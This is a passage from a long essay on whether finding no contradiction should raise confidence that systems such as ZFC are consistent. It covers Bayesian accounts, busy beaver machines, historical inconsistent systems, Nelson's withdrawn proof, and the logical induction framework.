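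However, this result depends on which sentences Nora leaves out. If Con(T, 1000) is true, it has a proof in B, and each line of that proof is also a sentence. If she added all these lines to her stock, along with the steps that connect them, coherence would require her to give Con(T, 1000) probability 1, so once again no evidence could raise it. She can't do this in practice, because the proof is far too long. But she can always add some sentences, and her probabilities may then have to change even though she hasn't observed anything. Gaifman accepts that probabilities shift with context, but I don't see a principled way to choose between contexts that give different answers.

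Coherence over the list also doesn't require Nora to put 0.1 in the first row. Garrabrant and colleagues raise this objection to proposals that relax the rules until somebody proves an implication, because those proposals leave open what probability to assign before the proof. They try to fill the gap with logical induction, which uses a sequence of probabilities that no efficient betting strategy can exploit without limit.

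### Should mathematicians be Bayesians at all?

Corfield thinks that Bayesian reasoning should extend to mathematics, at least up to a point. If it is supposed to handle every kind of uncertainty in science, it would be strange to need a second theory for uncertainty in mathematics. He follows George Pólya, a mathematician who wrote two volumes in 1954 on how mathematicians make plausible guesses. He also accepts that Bayesians must drop the assumption of logical omniscience.

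One of his examples concerns Fermat's Last Theorem. Assuming that ZFC proves the theorem, the theorem is true if ZFC is consistent. So a logically omniscient person who gave ZFC a 50% chance of being consistent should have given the theorem at least a 50% chance of being true, even decades before Andrew Wiles proved it. On any sensible account of evidence, mathematicians of the time could reasonably have been less confident than that.

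Mathematicians do act on probabilities short of certainty. Before anyone had proved that it is impossible to square the circle (to construct a square of the same area with ruler and compass), the French Academy of Sciences refused to examine the solutions that amateurs sent in every year. Corfield reconstructs this as a Bayesian judgement. The chance that an unknown author's proof was correct was the small chance that a solution existed times the small chance that this author had found it. Corfield also reports that Daniel Gorenstein, who led the project to classify the finite simple groups (the building blocks of finite symmetry), drew more confidence from nobody having found any further groups than from the proof itself. He notes that people often reason in the same way about ZFC, as Field did.

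The Bayesian approach can also explain why a few cases are sometimes stronger evidence than a billion. John McKay noticed that 196,884, a coefficient in a series from nineteenth-century work on elliptic curves, is one more than 196,883, a number describing a huge symmetry group called the monster. People told him he was talking nonsense. But the next coefficient, 21,493,760, is 21,296,876 + 196,883 + 1, and 21,296,876 also comes from the monster. After a few more such sums a connection was nearly certain, and Richard Borcherds eventually found it. Yet 1.5 billion confirmed cases of the Riemann hypothesis persuade mathematicians less than an analogy with a related theorem. The two examples differ in m, because the monster sums would be an incredible coincidence if there were no connection, whereas other patterns in the whole numbers have held for a very long time and then failed.

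Giving up omniscience doesn't guarantee that a reasoner will learn, however. Corfield discusses Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes complete ignorance about how often something happens. After k successes and no failures, the rule gives the probability that the next N attempts will all succeed as

> (k + 1) / (k + N + 1).

By Laplace's rule of succession, if a million proofs have produced no contradiction, the chance that the next billion will also produce none is about 0.1%. That chance falls towards zero as the number of further proofs grows, so the claim that no proof will ever produce a contradiction has probability zero, and no search can raise it. Roger Rosenkrantz, whom Corfield quotes, concludes that instances alone can't support a universal claim, but that background knowledge can give it a positive probability to begin with. For ZFC, that knowledge would have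 to come from the iterative conception of sets.

Corfield later thought that reviewers had taken him to be claiming too much. On an nLab page last revised in 2020, he says Bayesian ideas don't tell us much about what he considers the key issues in the philosophy of mathematics, such as what makes it rational to keep looking for better concepts of space or symmetry. But he still finds it very useful to think about plausibility in Bayesian terms.

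Shalizi is much less sympathetic. He agrees that the way mathematicians use analogies and judge which conjectures are promising deserves a formal theory, but he doesn't see how Bayesianism could provide one. In an addendum to his criticism, written after he read Corfield's book on the subject, he observes that Corfield disclaims logical omniscience without saying which formalism should replace standard probability theory. He suspects that Corfield doesn't realise how much of the standard theory he is giving up. Shalizi seems to be right about this. Hacking, Garber and Gaifman each show that someone can drop omniscience and still use Bayes' theorem, but each gives up part of what made the theorem compelling.

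His other objection is that a Bayesian has to invent a number for the probability of the known results if the conjecture is false, which for consistency is m. He calls this problem "crippling", but that is too strong, because whether confidence rises or falls doesn't depend on the exact number. Pólya held that evidence moves everyone's confidence in the same direction, but that the strength of the effect may differ from person to person.

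## How long a contradiction can stay hidden

People who agree on the formula can still put m almost anywhere between 0 and 1, so an estimate should be based on facts. We can use logic to study how long the shortest contradiction in a system could be, and history to see how long people took to find the contradictions we know about.

### No formula limits the search

Turing's work on computation rules out any method for calculating, from the number of symbols in a system's axioms, how long its shortest contradiction could be. With such a method, a reasoner could search up to that length with m = 0, and finding nothing would prove consistency.

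A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite table of instructions and an unlimited tape to write on. The rows of the table are its states. A machine that starts on a blank tape either halts or runs forever. Determining which it will do is called the halting problem, and no mechanical procedure solves it for every machine.

Take any machine M and add to Robinson arithmetic the axiom "M never halts".

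- If M halts, say after 500 steps, those steps are a finite calculation, and Robinson arithmetic can reproduce it. The system therefore proves that M halts, which contradicts the new axiom.
- If M never halts, the new axiom is true, and so are the old ones. True statements about whole numbers can't lead to a contradiction.

So the system is inconsistent exactly when M halts. Suppose there were a computable function f such that every inconsistent system with n symbols in its axioms had a contradiction of length at most f(n). We could then find out whether M halts by writing down its system, calculating f(n) and checking every proof up to that length. M would halt if and only if we found a contradiction. That would solve the halting problem, so there is no such function.

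So for any computable function proposed as a limit, there is an inconsistent system whose shortest contradiction is longer. This is true of 2ⁿ and of a tower of n twos, each the exponent of the one below. Adding induction to the base arithmetic shortens many of these contradictions, because a proof by induction can cover a trillion similar steps in a few lines. But the same argument applies to the stronger arithmetic, so there is still no computable limit.

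However, this is a result about the worst systems of each size. Someone estimating m also wants to know how common such systems are.

### Programs that look endless and then stop

The forum poster thought that if a program has run for a very long time and seems to contain an ever-growing recursion, we have good reason to believe it never halts, even without a proof. A commenter replied that busy beavers look like this for most of their run and then halt. A busy beaver is the longest-running of all the halting machines with the same number of states. The commenter added that many useful programs also run for a long time without any easily recognised loop before they finish.

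Let S(n) be the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states and two symbols can take before halting, if it starts on a blank tape. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) proved that the fifth is 47,176,870, using Coq, a program that checks formal proofs. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found a machine that takes that many steps in 1989, and in 1990 Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove that this was the maximum.

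The longest known run of a six-state Turing machine that halts is already longer than a tower of twos whose height is a tower of 65,536 twos. Aaronson explains in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* that the maximum run length grows with the number of states faster than any computable sequence, because a computable upper bound on it could be used to solve the halting problem.

The commenter is right that such programs exist, and for five states we can say how rare they are. After leaving out duplicates and machines that differ only in instructions they never reach, Blanchard and colleagues had to settle whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. Of these, 48,379,894 do. All but 183 of the halting machines halted during a routine check for loops, which runs each machine for a limited number of steps. If we treat that check as the search, m is 183 divided by 48,379,894, or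 about one in 264,000.

That figure may seem unfair to the commenter, since most of the machines that don't halt fall into a loop that the check recognises. Removing those as well leaves about six million machines that neither halted nor showed a simple loop. The 183 late halters are about one in 33,000 of these, so very few were going to halt even among five-state machines that look complicated.

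An irregular run can also mislead in the other direction. The five-state machine Skelet #1 behaves chaotically for more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps, then repeats a pattern forever.

For some machines, we have better evidence than a long run. Antihydra, which has six states, amounts to a calculation that starts from 8. If the current number x is even, the next is 3x/2, and if x is odd, the next is (3x − 1)/2. This gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. The machine halts only if, at some point, more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones have appeared. If odd and even numbers come up roughly like coin tosses, the chance of this ever happening is less than one in 10²²⁴'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. Nobody has proved that Antihydra never halts, and almost all the confidence that it doesn't comes from understanding what would have to happen for it to halt. Blanchard and colleagues caution that bad probabilistic models can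 also predict, with probability 1, that a machine will halt when it provably never does.

### The theorem that long runs rarely end

Calude and Stay's *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* (2008) seems to offer the commenter a general answer. It proves that for any positive probability, such as one in a million, we can calculate a time T after which a program that is still running has less than that probability of ever halting. If we could apply this to a program that searches for contradictions, we would have a value for m without any history.

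The result depends on what "chance" means. Calude and Stay choose an N-bit program at random, with every such program equally likely, and also choose a running time at random. Whole numbers can't all be equally likely, so they have to assume some other distribution over times. They require only that a computer can calculate this distribution and how quickly the probabilities of late times shrink.

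In their main example, the probability of time i is proportional to 2⁻ⁱ divided by the number of steps the i-th program takes to halt, or zero if that program never halts. The probabilities therefore shrink at least as fast as the probability of getting i heads in a row. The total probability of all times after T is below 2⁻ᵏ once T exceeds k plus a constant that depends on the type of machine. For a tolerance of one in a million, k is 20, so the program only has to run for 20 steps more than the constant.

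This can't be a realistic estimate for programs in general, since it would let us dismiss most of mathematics after a fraction of a second. The proof adds up the probabilities of the late times, which the assumed distribution had already made small. Calude and Stay reply that any distribution must make sufficiently long times rare, so in the limit the choice doesn't matter much. That is true, but times may become rare after a thousand steps under one distribution and only after 10¹⁰⁰ under another, and an observer who has waited a million steps needs to know which to use.

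A second argument does not depend on the assumed distribution. If a short program halts at time t, then t has a short description, namely "run this program and count the steps". Most large numbers have no short description. So if a program of N bits is still running after about 2²ᴺ steps (times a constant), it can halt only at a time that has one, and such times make up a smaller and smaller fraction of all numbers.

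This is correct but is little evidence of whether the program will halt, because the program needs only one exceptional time to halt at, and the busy beavers do halt at such times. There are at most 2ᴺ programs of N bits, so they have at most 2ᴺ halting times, and any finite set of times is a vanishing fraction of all times.

Calude and Stay call it hopeless to carry out the computations their approach requires for most interesting conjectures. One could design a universal machine (a machine that can run any program) with a one-symbol instruction for testing the Riemann hypothesis, but the conjecture would then pass its threshold absurdly early. With a more natural machine, they cite a program of 7,780 bits, for which the threshold in the second argument is above 10⁴⁶⁰⁰ steps.

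Their title does have some direct support, though. Calude, Dinneen and Shu (2002), in *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness*, ran every program of up to 84 bits for 100 instructions on one simple type of machine. They then proved that none of the programs still running would ever halt.

Axiom systems made by people may not behave like these samples, because nobody chooses them at random. A random list of axioms will often contain an obvious contradiction, but a logician who notices one in their own axioms fixes it before publishing. Any contradictions left in published systems are therefore likely to be harder to find.

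The busy beaver contest shows how much selection can matter. In 1983 the University of Dortmund held a two-day competition to find five-state machines that run for a long time and then halt, and the winning entry ran for 134,467 steps. The figure of one in 33,000 doesn't apply to machines from that competition, because the competitors were looking for the exceptions. Some logicians, though they aren't trying to hide contradictions, look for the strongest axioms that are still consistent, which takes them closer to inconsistency than a random choice might.

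### A small machine that searches set theory

BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* records successive attempts to build the smallest Turing machine that halts only if set theory is inconsistent. The first machine on its list whose behaviour ZFC can't settle dates from May 2016. It had 7,910 states and relied on a result by the logician Harvey Friedman that has no published proof. Later that month, Stefan O'Rear reduced the number of states to 748. The record as of October 2026 is a formally verified 215-state machine by Vladimir Reshetnikov. It searches the proofs of ZF and halts if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. Since ZFC is consistent if ZF is, the machine halts exactly when ZFC is inconsistent.

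If this machine runs for more than S(215) steps, it will never halt, and ZFC is consistent. But S(215) is far larger than the six-state figure, and if ZF is consistent, ZF can't prove its value.

Suppose a computer searches for a contradiction in ZFC by checking every string of symbols from an alphabet of 20, in order of length, at a billion strings per second. After a century it will have checked about 3 × 10¹⁸ strings, which covers every string of up to 14 symbols. The axioms of set theory are longer than that, so a proof of a contradiction can't fit into 14 symbols even if ZFC is inconsistent. So m is 1 for this search, and finding no contradiction in a century is no evidence that ZFC is consistent.

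The charitable reading of the forum post, in which the agent watches a machine look for contradictions, therefore fails if the machine uses brute force. Mathematicians do much better because they don't search in order of length. They can follow one idea through a hundred-page proof and ignore almost all the strings in between, so we have to judge their value of m from what they have found.

### Five systems that failed

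The following table lists five serious proposals that turned out to be inconsistent.

| System | Proposed | Refuted | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frege's *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* | 1893 | 1902, by Russell | 9 |
| Church's foundation for logic | 1932 | 1935, by Kleene and Rosser | 3 |
| Quine's *Mathematical Logic* | 1940 | 1942, by Rosser | 2 |
| Reinhardt's axiom, added to ZFC | 1967 | 1971, by Kunen | 4 |
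| Martin-Löf's theory of types | 1971 | 1972, by Girard | 1 |

Frege's system failed because of Russell's paradox about collections. Alonzo Church wanted to base logic on functions instead of sets. He revised his axioms in 1933, but his students Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser derived a contradiction by adapting an older paradox about numbers that can be defined in words. Church kept the part that deals only with functions, now called the lambda calculus, and he and Rosser proved it consistent in 1936.

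Rosser also found the contradiction in the system of W. V. Quine's textbook. It was the Burali-Forti paradox. If the collection of all ordinals is a set, it has an ordinal of its own that must be larger than every ordinal, including itself. Per Martin-Löf's theory included a type of all types, and Jean-Yves Girard adapted the same paradox to it. Girard's contradiction is long when written out in full, and Antonius Hurkens published a much shorter one in 1995. Girard still found the long version within about a year, because he knew which idea to try.

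William Reinhardt's axiom postulates a way of mapping the universe of sets into itself that moves some sets but preserves every truth about them. Kenneth Kunen refuted it with a theorem in infinite combinatorics that depends on the axiom of choice, rather than by finding a known paradox in it. Whether Reinhardt's axiom is consistent without choice has been an open question for more than half a century.

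The table omits Frege's attempted repair, which would make it look less reassuring. When Frege learned of Russell's paradox, he added an appendix to his second volume, published in 1903, in which he weakened the axiom responsible. Stanisław Leśniewski showed in 1938 that the weakened axiom still leads to a contradiction if there are at least two objects. The contradiction stayed hidden for 35 years mainly because hardly anybody worked with the repaired system. Frege had lost confidence in the repair long before 1938.

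### False theorems in proof assistants

Proof assistants are programs, such as Coq, that accept a proof only if every step follows their rules. Occasionally someone gets one to accept a proof of a plainly false statement. The cause is usually a programming error rather than a flaw in the underlying logic, but either way, users can then prove every statement with the program.

One such error in Coq was in a fast method for evaluating expressions. The method gave wrong answers for data types with more than about 250 alternatives because it confused some of the alternatives with each other, so someone could prove that two different things were equal. The faulty code was part of Coq from 2007, but the error wasn't discovered until 2015. Coq had many expert users in that time, but they rarely needed a type with so many alternatives.

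In 2015, Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu described a different problem in Isabelle, another widely used proof assistant. Isabelle checked definitions for circularity but missed circles that went through the definition of a type. One could start with a statement c, define a type T whose members are the truth values "true" and c, and then define c as the statement that T has more than one member. If c is true, T has only one member, so c is false, and if c is false, T has two members, so c is true.

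No ordinary project would define anything in this way. Both errors support the earlier argument that routine work is a weak test of the parts of a system it doesn't use. Coq's users missed the error for eight years, which also shows that having many users doesn't guarantee a low m.

These errors still matter for recent results. Blanchard and colleagues report that after the five-state proof appeared, Coq experts reviewed it to rule out that it depended on an undiscovered error. The verification of the 215-state machine also relies on Coq, now called Rocq. According to BusyBeaverWiki, Rocq's logic is stronger than ZF, so anyone who doubts ZF can hardly take Rocq's consistency for granted.

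### Systems that have lasted

Peano arithmetic dates from 1889, although its modern form is later. Axiomatic set theory dates from 1908, or from 1922 if we count from the axiom of replacement. Nobody has found a contradiction in either. Most logicians believe that both are consistent, but that is the point in dispute, so we can't simply count them as known examples of consistent systems.

Quine's *New Foundations*, a set theory he proposed in 1937, allows a set of all sets, which ZFC forbids. It avoids Russell's paradox by restricting the conditions that can define a set. It must be possible to give each variable in the condition a number so that wherever the condition contains "x is a member of y", y's number is one higher than x's. The condition "x is not a member of x" fails because x's number can't be one higher than itself.

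Logicians had doubts about New Foundations. Nobody had a clear picture of a universe in which its axioms would be true, and Ernst Specker proved in 1953 that it refutes the axiom of choice. In 1969 Ronald Jensen proved the consistency of a variant that allows objects besides the empty set to have no members, but his proof didn't extend to the original system. Randall Holmes worked for many years on a proof for the original, which other logicians found extremely hard to check. In 2024 Sky Wilshaw finished verifying a version of the proof in the proof assistant Lean.

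So no one found a contradiction in New Foundations in 87 years, and it contained none. This is close to the known consistent theory that Dummett asked for, although Lean's logic is stronger than ZFC, and a thorough sceptic would ask why we should trust that logic.

Quine's *Mathematical Logic* added larger collections, called classes, to New Foundations, but his first attempt allowed the Burali-Forti paradox back in. Hao Wang found a better version in 1950 and proved that it is consistent if New Foundations is. Quine had produced two closely related systems within three years. Logicians found the contradiction in *Mathematical Logic* in two years, whereas New Foundations survived until someone proved it consistent. We would expect this if m were fairly low, but it is only one pair of systems.

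### A rough value for m

Suppose we treat the five systems in the table as a sample of inconsistent systems, and m is the probability that such a system would get through its first century without anyone finding a contradiction, as ZFC has. People found a contradiction in each of the five within a century, but five cases are too few to justify m = 0, so we can use Laplace's rule of succession. After five discoveries and no misses, the rule gives a probability of 6/7 that people would find a contradiction in the next such system within a century too. Therefore m = 1/7, or about 0.14.

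With c = 0.95 for ZFC, this raises the probability of consistency to about 0.993, and with c = 0.5 it raises it to 0.875. Both are respectable increases, and the second is large enough to matter to anyone with serious doubts. But I wouldn't put much weight on the figure of 0.14, for several reasons.

The sample is very small. If m were 0.3, five discoveries in five cases would still have a 17% chance of occurring. A larger problem is the sampling bias discussed under Dummett's objection. If five other well-known systems contain contradictions that people have missed for a century, the rule would give 6/12, or 0.5. Every known case is a discovery, so adding more cases will always lower the estimate, even when the discovery took a long time, as adding Frege's repair lowers it from 1/7 to 1/8.

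The risk of exposure must differ a great deal between inconsistent systems, so the average time in the table, 3.8 years, can't give a reliable estimate of how likely one is to survive for a century. If every inconsistent system had the same risk each year, that chance would be less than one in 200 billion. But on the same assumption, Frege's repair had only about a one in 10,000 chance of lasting the 35 years it did.

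Much of that difference comes from how closely people look. Frege's book had few readers, and Russell found the contradiction more through his own work on infinite collections than through years of studying Frege's system. ZFC has had far more attention than any of the five, which suggests that its m is lower than 0.14. But four of the five failed because of versions of known paradoxes, which Zermelo designed his axioms to block. The methods that worked quickly on the other systems therefore had little chance of working on his, which suggests that m is higher.

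The result also depends on which systems we compare with ZFC. If we include every inconsistent system that a student wrote and a teacher quickly refuted, m falls close to zero. If we include only systems that thousands of mathematicians have used for decades, there are no refuted cases left, and we can't estimate m from the record. The five systems in the table fall between these extremes, because experts proposed them seriously but few people had used most of them for long. Given these points, one could reasonably choose 0.05 or 0.5. A value of 0.999 would be much harder to justify, because the search for contradictions would have to be almost useless for ZFC even though it succeeded within a decade on all five of the others.

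### Edward Nelson's proof

On 26 September 2011, Edward Nelson, a respected mathematician at Princeton, announced on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list that he had proved Peano arithmetic inconsistent, and included an outline of the proof. He had doubted for decades that the whole numbers form a completed totality, and had openly tried to find a contradiction.

The outline used a theorem of Gregory Chaitin. For any consistent theory of arithmetic, there is a limit ℓ such that the theory can't prove of any particular number that its shortest description takes more than ℓ bits. The limit has to be large enough that the theory itself can be described in fewer than ℓ bits. Nelson applied the theorem to a long series of restricted versions of arithmetic, with the same ℓ each time.

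Terence Tao objected in a discussion on a mathematics blog that the argument needed more than 2^ℓ versions, but there are fewer than 2^ℓ descriptions shorter than ℓ bits. Some version in the series would therefore need a description of at least ℓ bits, and the theorem would no longer apply.

Nelson at first disagreed, but after a further exchange he accepted the error and withdrew the claim on 1 October. He kept working on the problem until his death in 2014. Sam Buss and Tao later wrote an afterword to his last manuscript, explaining why they thought its argument also failed.

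During the episode, participants in an online discussion asked each other how much their probabilities had changed. Before the announcement, one participant might have given arithmetic a 99.9% chance of being consistent. He said the announcement had obviously raised his estimate of the chance of a contradiction, since a respectable mathematician is more likely to claim a contradiction if there is one. His estimate fell when Tao objected, rose a little when Nelson answered, and fell again when Tao replied and the participant finally had a coherent guess at what the two were arguing about.

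If such a claim is 20 times as likely when arithmetic is inconsistent as when it is consistent, the participant's probability of inconsistency would rise from 0.1% to about 2%. The factor of 20 is a guess, and the participants disagreed about which considerations should inform it. One thought that Nelson's claim differed from the many failed proofs about famous open problems, because thousands of people work on those problems and hardly anyone looks for a contradiction in arithmetic. The other replied that this was a reason for more doubt. Someone who works alone can't learn from other people's failed attempts, and someone who spends decades on a project most colleagues consider a waste of time may want a particular answer too much.

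Once Nelson had withdrawn the proof, his announcement was no longer a reason to think arithmetic inconsistent. His work was also a failed search by a skilled mathematician who badly wanted to succeed, so in principle confidence in its consistency should have ended slightly higher than it began. The increase would be tiny for anyone who already knew that he had been trying for decades. The participant who had started at 99.9% wasn't sure how much of his change in confidence was a response to evidence. He said some of it came from getting a shock and thinking about the question much more carefully.

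## What a limited reasoner can learn about consistency

The second commenter in the forum exchange wanted a progressive method. Logicians have had a very simple one for consistency since 1965. Later methods are also meant to give a degree of confidence in the meantime. In logical induction, the most developed of these, finding no contradiction can raise the probability of consistency, but the theory doesn't determine by how much on any given day.

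### Saying "consistent" until a contradiction appears

Suppose a machine checks the proofs of a system T in order of length. Each day it prints "consistent" if it has found no contradiction so far, and "inconsistent" if it has. The machine changes its answer at most once, and the answer is eventually right whatever T is. But if T is consistent, nobody can ever tell from watching the machine that its current answer is final.

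Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold each published a theory of such procedures in 1965, in which a machine may change its answer any finite number of times as long as it eventually settles on the right one. Putnam called the properties a machine can determine this way "trial and error predicates".

Some questions require the machine to be able to change its answer more than once. Suppose an agent has added a new axiom A to T and wants to know whether A introduced an inconsistency, meaning that T is consistent but T plus A is not. The machine starts with "no", switches to "yes" if it finds a contradiction in T plus A, and switches back to "no" if it later finds one in T alone.

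This gets round the first commenter's question about undecidability, because the machine never has to announce that it has finished.

However, the machine prints the same word after a second and after a century, so its output doesn't reflect how long the search has gone on. Replacing the words with probabilities doesn't help much. One reasoner might start with a 50% probability that the system is consistent and halve the remaining doubt every day that no contradiction appears. Another might stay at 1% for a million years before starting to do the same. If both drop to zero when a contradiction turns up, both end up right about every system. So requiring a reasoner to be right in the end doesn't determine how much a century without a contradiction should raise the probability of consistency.

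### Probabilities that are coherent only in the limit

No machine can calculate a coherent assignment of probabilities over a consistent base theory with enough arithmetic, even to within 0.2. A coherent assignment gives every provable sentence probability 1 and every refutable sentence probability 0, so the machine's estimates would be at least 0.8 for the provable sentences and at most 0.2 for the refutable ones. The machine could then sort all sentences into two piles, with the provable sentences in one and the refutable sentences in the other, and logicians have long known that no machine can do this.

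Putnam wanted a theory of evidence that covers the whole language of science and still gives probabilities that a learning machine could use. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, examine what becomes possible when those requirements are relaxed. In a framework that Gaifman and Marc Snir published in 1982, every true sentence of arithmetic has probability 1. No formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities, because "has probability 1" would then define arithmetical truth, and Alfred Tarski proved that no formula does that. Mercier and colleagues find that the most natural weaker framework, based on provability instead of truth, does allow probabilities that arithmetic can define, though a machine still can't compute them.

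So a machine can at best produce a sequence of probability assignments that approaches a coherent one. Abram Demski described a way to do this in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012). His method builds a theory at random by drawing one sentence after another, with shorter sentences more likely, and keeping each one that is consistent with those already kept. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up in the finished theory.

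A computer can't check directly that a new sentence is consistent with the old ones, so it approximates the check by keeping the sentence until a contradiction appears, then throwing it out and reconsidering whatever it added later. This amounts to running Putnam and Gold's method inside every random theory.

A failed search can change the approximation's probabilities. Suppose that 10% of the random theories contain the sentence "T has a contradiction of up to 1,000 symbols". If somebody searches that far and finds nothing, the computer removes the sentence from all of them, and its probability falls to zero. The probability that T is consistent will usually rise, much as Nora's did when a search removed the first row of her table.

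In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) agree that Demski's method is coherent in the limit, but they point out that this property guarantees little. A reasoner could give a probability of 100% to two incompatible claims, that a certain program outputs 0 and that it outputs 1, and still be coherent in the limit if it corrected the mistake once the program had finished running. If the program takes longer than a human lifetime to run, the correction comes too late to help anyone.

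### Prices, theorems and traders

Garrabrant and colleagues wanted probabilities that become sensible well before proofs are found. They define this by treating probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 90 cents corresponds to a probability of 90%. A program publishes a new list of prices every day, and anyone may buy or sell at those prices. The sequence of lists is the *market*.

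A *deductive process* releases theorems a few at a time. In the standard example, by day n it has released every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.

A *trader* is a program that reads the date and the price history, then places orders. On day n, it may run only for a number of steps polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. This restriction makes the theory suitable for limited reasoners because it rules out traders that win only by doing enormous calculations.

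We also need to value shares in sentences that nobody has proved or refuted yet. To do this, we consider every way of marking sentences true or false that agrees with the theorems released so far and with the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Each way gives a possible total value for the trader's cash and shares. A trader *exploits* the market if these possible values, taken over all days, never fall below some fixed level but rise without limit. Such a trader can win any amount while risking only a limited amount.

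Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. If the deductive process releases the theorem on day 40, the trader has spent $20 by then, which is the most it could have lost. Its 40 shares are now worth $40, and each further share adds 50 cents of profit, so the trader exploits the market.

A trader can also profit without a proof of any sentence it buys. If S costs 20 cents and not-S costs 30 cents, ten shares of each cost $5 in total. One of the two must be true, so the shares are worth $10 together, even if no one ever finds out which.

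A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion*, and is called a *logical inductor*, if no efficient trader exploits it. The criterion is weaker than the requirement in the usual betting argument for coherence, which forbids every sure loss. It allows the bookmaker who had found a contradiction of 900 symbols to take 90 cents from Nora. It even allows a million such losses, as long as no efficient strategy can keep winning forever on a limited stake.

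Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can produce such a market, roughly as follows:

1. List all the efficient traders.
2. Give each of them a budget, and scale down any order that might lose more than the budget allows.
3. Combine them into one big trader, which takes more of them into account each day and gives those further down the list less weight.
4. Each day, work out what the big trader would order at any given prices, and publish prices at which its orders can gain at most a tiny amount.

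The last step needs care because orders and prices depend on each other. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader profits by buying it below 50 cents and selling it at 50 cents or more, but if the trader switched abruptly between the two, no price would be stable. The definition therefore requires orders to change continuously with prices, so between a price at which the trader buys and one at which it sells, there is one at which it does neither. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this argument to all the prices at once.

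### Why the prices run ahead of the proofs

The central result for consistency is *provability induction*. If a program can quickly write out a list of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, then the price of φₙ on day n tends to $1 as n grows, even if the proofs are extremely long.

To see why, suppose that the price of φₙ on day n were below 95 cents on infinitely many days. A trader could then do this:

1. Wait for a day n on which φₙ costs less than 95 cents, and buy one share.
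2. Wait until the deductive process has proved φₙ, so that the share is certainly worth $1. The profit is at least 5 cents.
3. Start again.

Every sentence on the list is a theorem, so the trader never waits forever for a proof. It never has more than one unproved share, so it never risks more than 95 cents of its own money, and after 20 million rounds it has made at least a million dollars. A logical inductor can't be exploited this way, so its price for φₙ on day n can be below 95 cents only finitely many times. The same argument works for 99 cents or any other price below $1.

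The full proof deals with two complications. The trader's orders have to change continuously with the price, so it buys a fraction of a share when the price is near the threshold. The trader also may not have time to check in a single day whether φₙ has been proved, so each day it runs the check for as long as it can, and it treats φₙ as unproved until the check succeeds.

Likewise, if every sentence on such a list is refutable, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to zero, because otherwise a trader could keep selling overpriced shares.

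Garrabrant and colleagues compare the list to the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated formulas without giving proofs. They compare the prices to the beliefs of G. H. Hardy, who tried to verify those formulas. Once enough of Ramanujan's claims had turned out to be correct, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before he had proved it.

### Trust in bounded consistency

To apply this to consistency, let T be a consistent system and f any function that a machine can compute. Consider the list

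> Con(T, f(1)), Con(T, f(2)), Con(T, f(3)), …

Since T is consistent, a finite calculation would verify each sentence Con(T, f(n)), so any consistent base theory with enough arithmetic proves it. Each sentence is also easy to write down, because it contains the definition of f and the number n rather than the value f(n). By provability induction, the price of Con(T, f(n)) on day n tends to $1.

The function f can grow extremely fast. For example, f(n) can be Ack(n, n), where Ack is the Ackermann function, which soon outgrows any tower of exponents of fixed height. The first three values of Ack(n, n) are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth is a tower of seven twos, minus 3. The sentence "T has no contradiction of up to Ack(4, 4) symbols" fits on one line, but no computer could check it by going through the proofs. Yet from some day on, the price of Con(T, Ack(n, n)) on day n is always above 99 cents,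 and by day n the deductive process has released only theorems with proofs of up to n characters.

Garrabrant and colleagues state this first for the system that supplies the inductor's theorems, then for every other consistent system, including stronger ones. If ZFC is consistent, an inductor over Peano arithmetic becomes confident that ZFC has no proof of a contradiction within any given computable length. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's second theorem, because each sentence on the list concerns only finitely many proofs.

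Someone as determined as Nelson could also write a program that tries a new way to derive a contradiction from Peano arithmetic every day, with each attempt eventually ending. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, each attempt fails, and running it to the end proves that it fails. The price on day n of "attempt n will succeed" therefore tends to zero, however long the attempts take.

### Distrust of inconsistent systems

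Garrabrant and colleagues call these two theorems on their own "unimpressive", because any method that assumes consistency until someone proves otherwise also satisfies them. The method of Putnam and Gold, for example, would give every Con(T, f(n)) a price of $1 from the first day. That price is always right if T is consistent, and if T is inconsistent, the method eventually stops assigning that price, though perhaps only after a very long time.

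The two methods differ on a list of inconsistent systems. Suppose a program can quickly write out descriptions of systems T₁, T₂, T₃, …, all inconsistent. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of "Tₙ is inconsistent" on day n tends to $1. This also follows from provability induction, because "Tₙ is inconsistent" is a theorem whenever it is true, although its proof may be far too long for anyone to find by day n.

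We can make such a list from computer programs. Let the n-th program count up to Ack(n, n) and then stop, and let Tₙ be Robinson arithmetic with the added axiom that the n-th program never stops. As in the earlier construction from Turing machines, every Tₙ is inconsistent, but the shortest contradictions soon become far too long for a search that covers only proofs of up to n characters by day n. The method of Putnam and Gold eventually corrects each of its mistakes, but from some day on it is always wrong about the newest system. A logical inductor is wrong about the newest system by more than a cent on only finitely many days.

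A logical inductor assigns a low probability of consistency to inconsistent systems early on and a high probability to consistent ones, provided that the two kinds come in separate lists and a program can write out each list quickly. This is harder than calling every system inconsistent, which would be right about the inconsistent systems but wrong about every consistent one.

Real systems don't come sorted this way. Suppose the systems on a list are mixed, and 70% of them have no contradiction of up to f(n) symbols, where n is the system's place on the list. Suppose also that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out a part of the list where the proportion is different. Another theorem in *Logical Induction* then implies that the price of Con(Tₙ, f(n)) on day n tends to 70 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the theorem with remote digits of π. If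 nobody has an efficient way to predict the digit in place Ack(n, n), the price of "this digit is a 7" tends to 10 cents.

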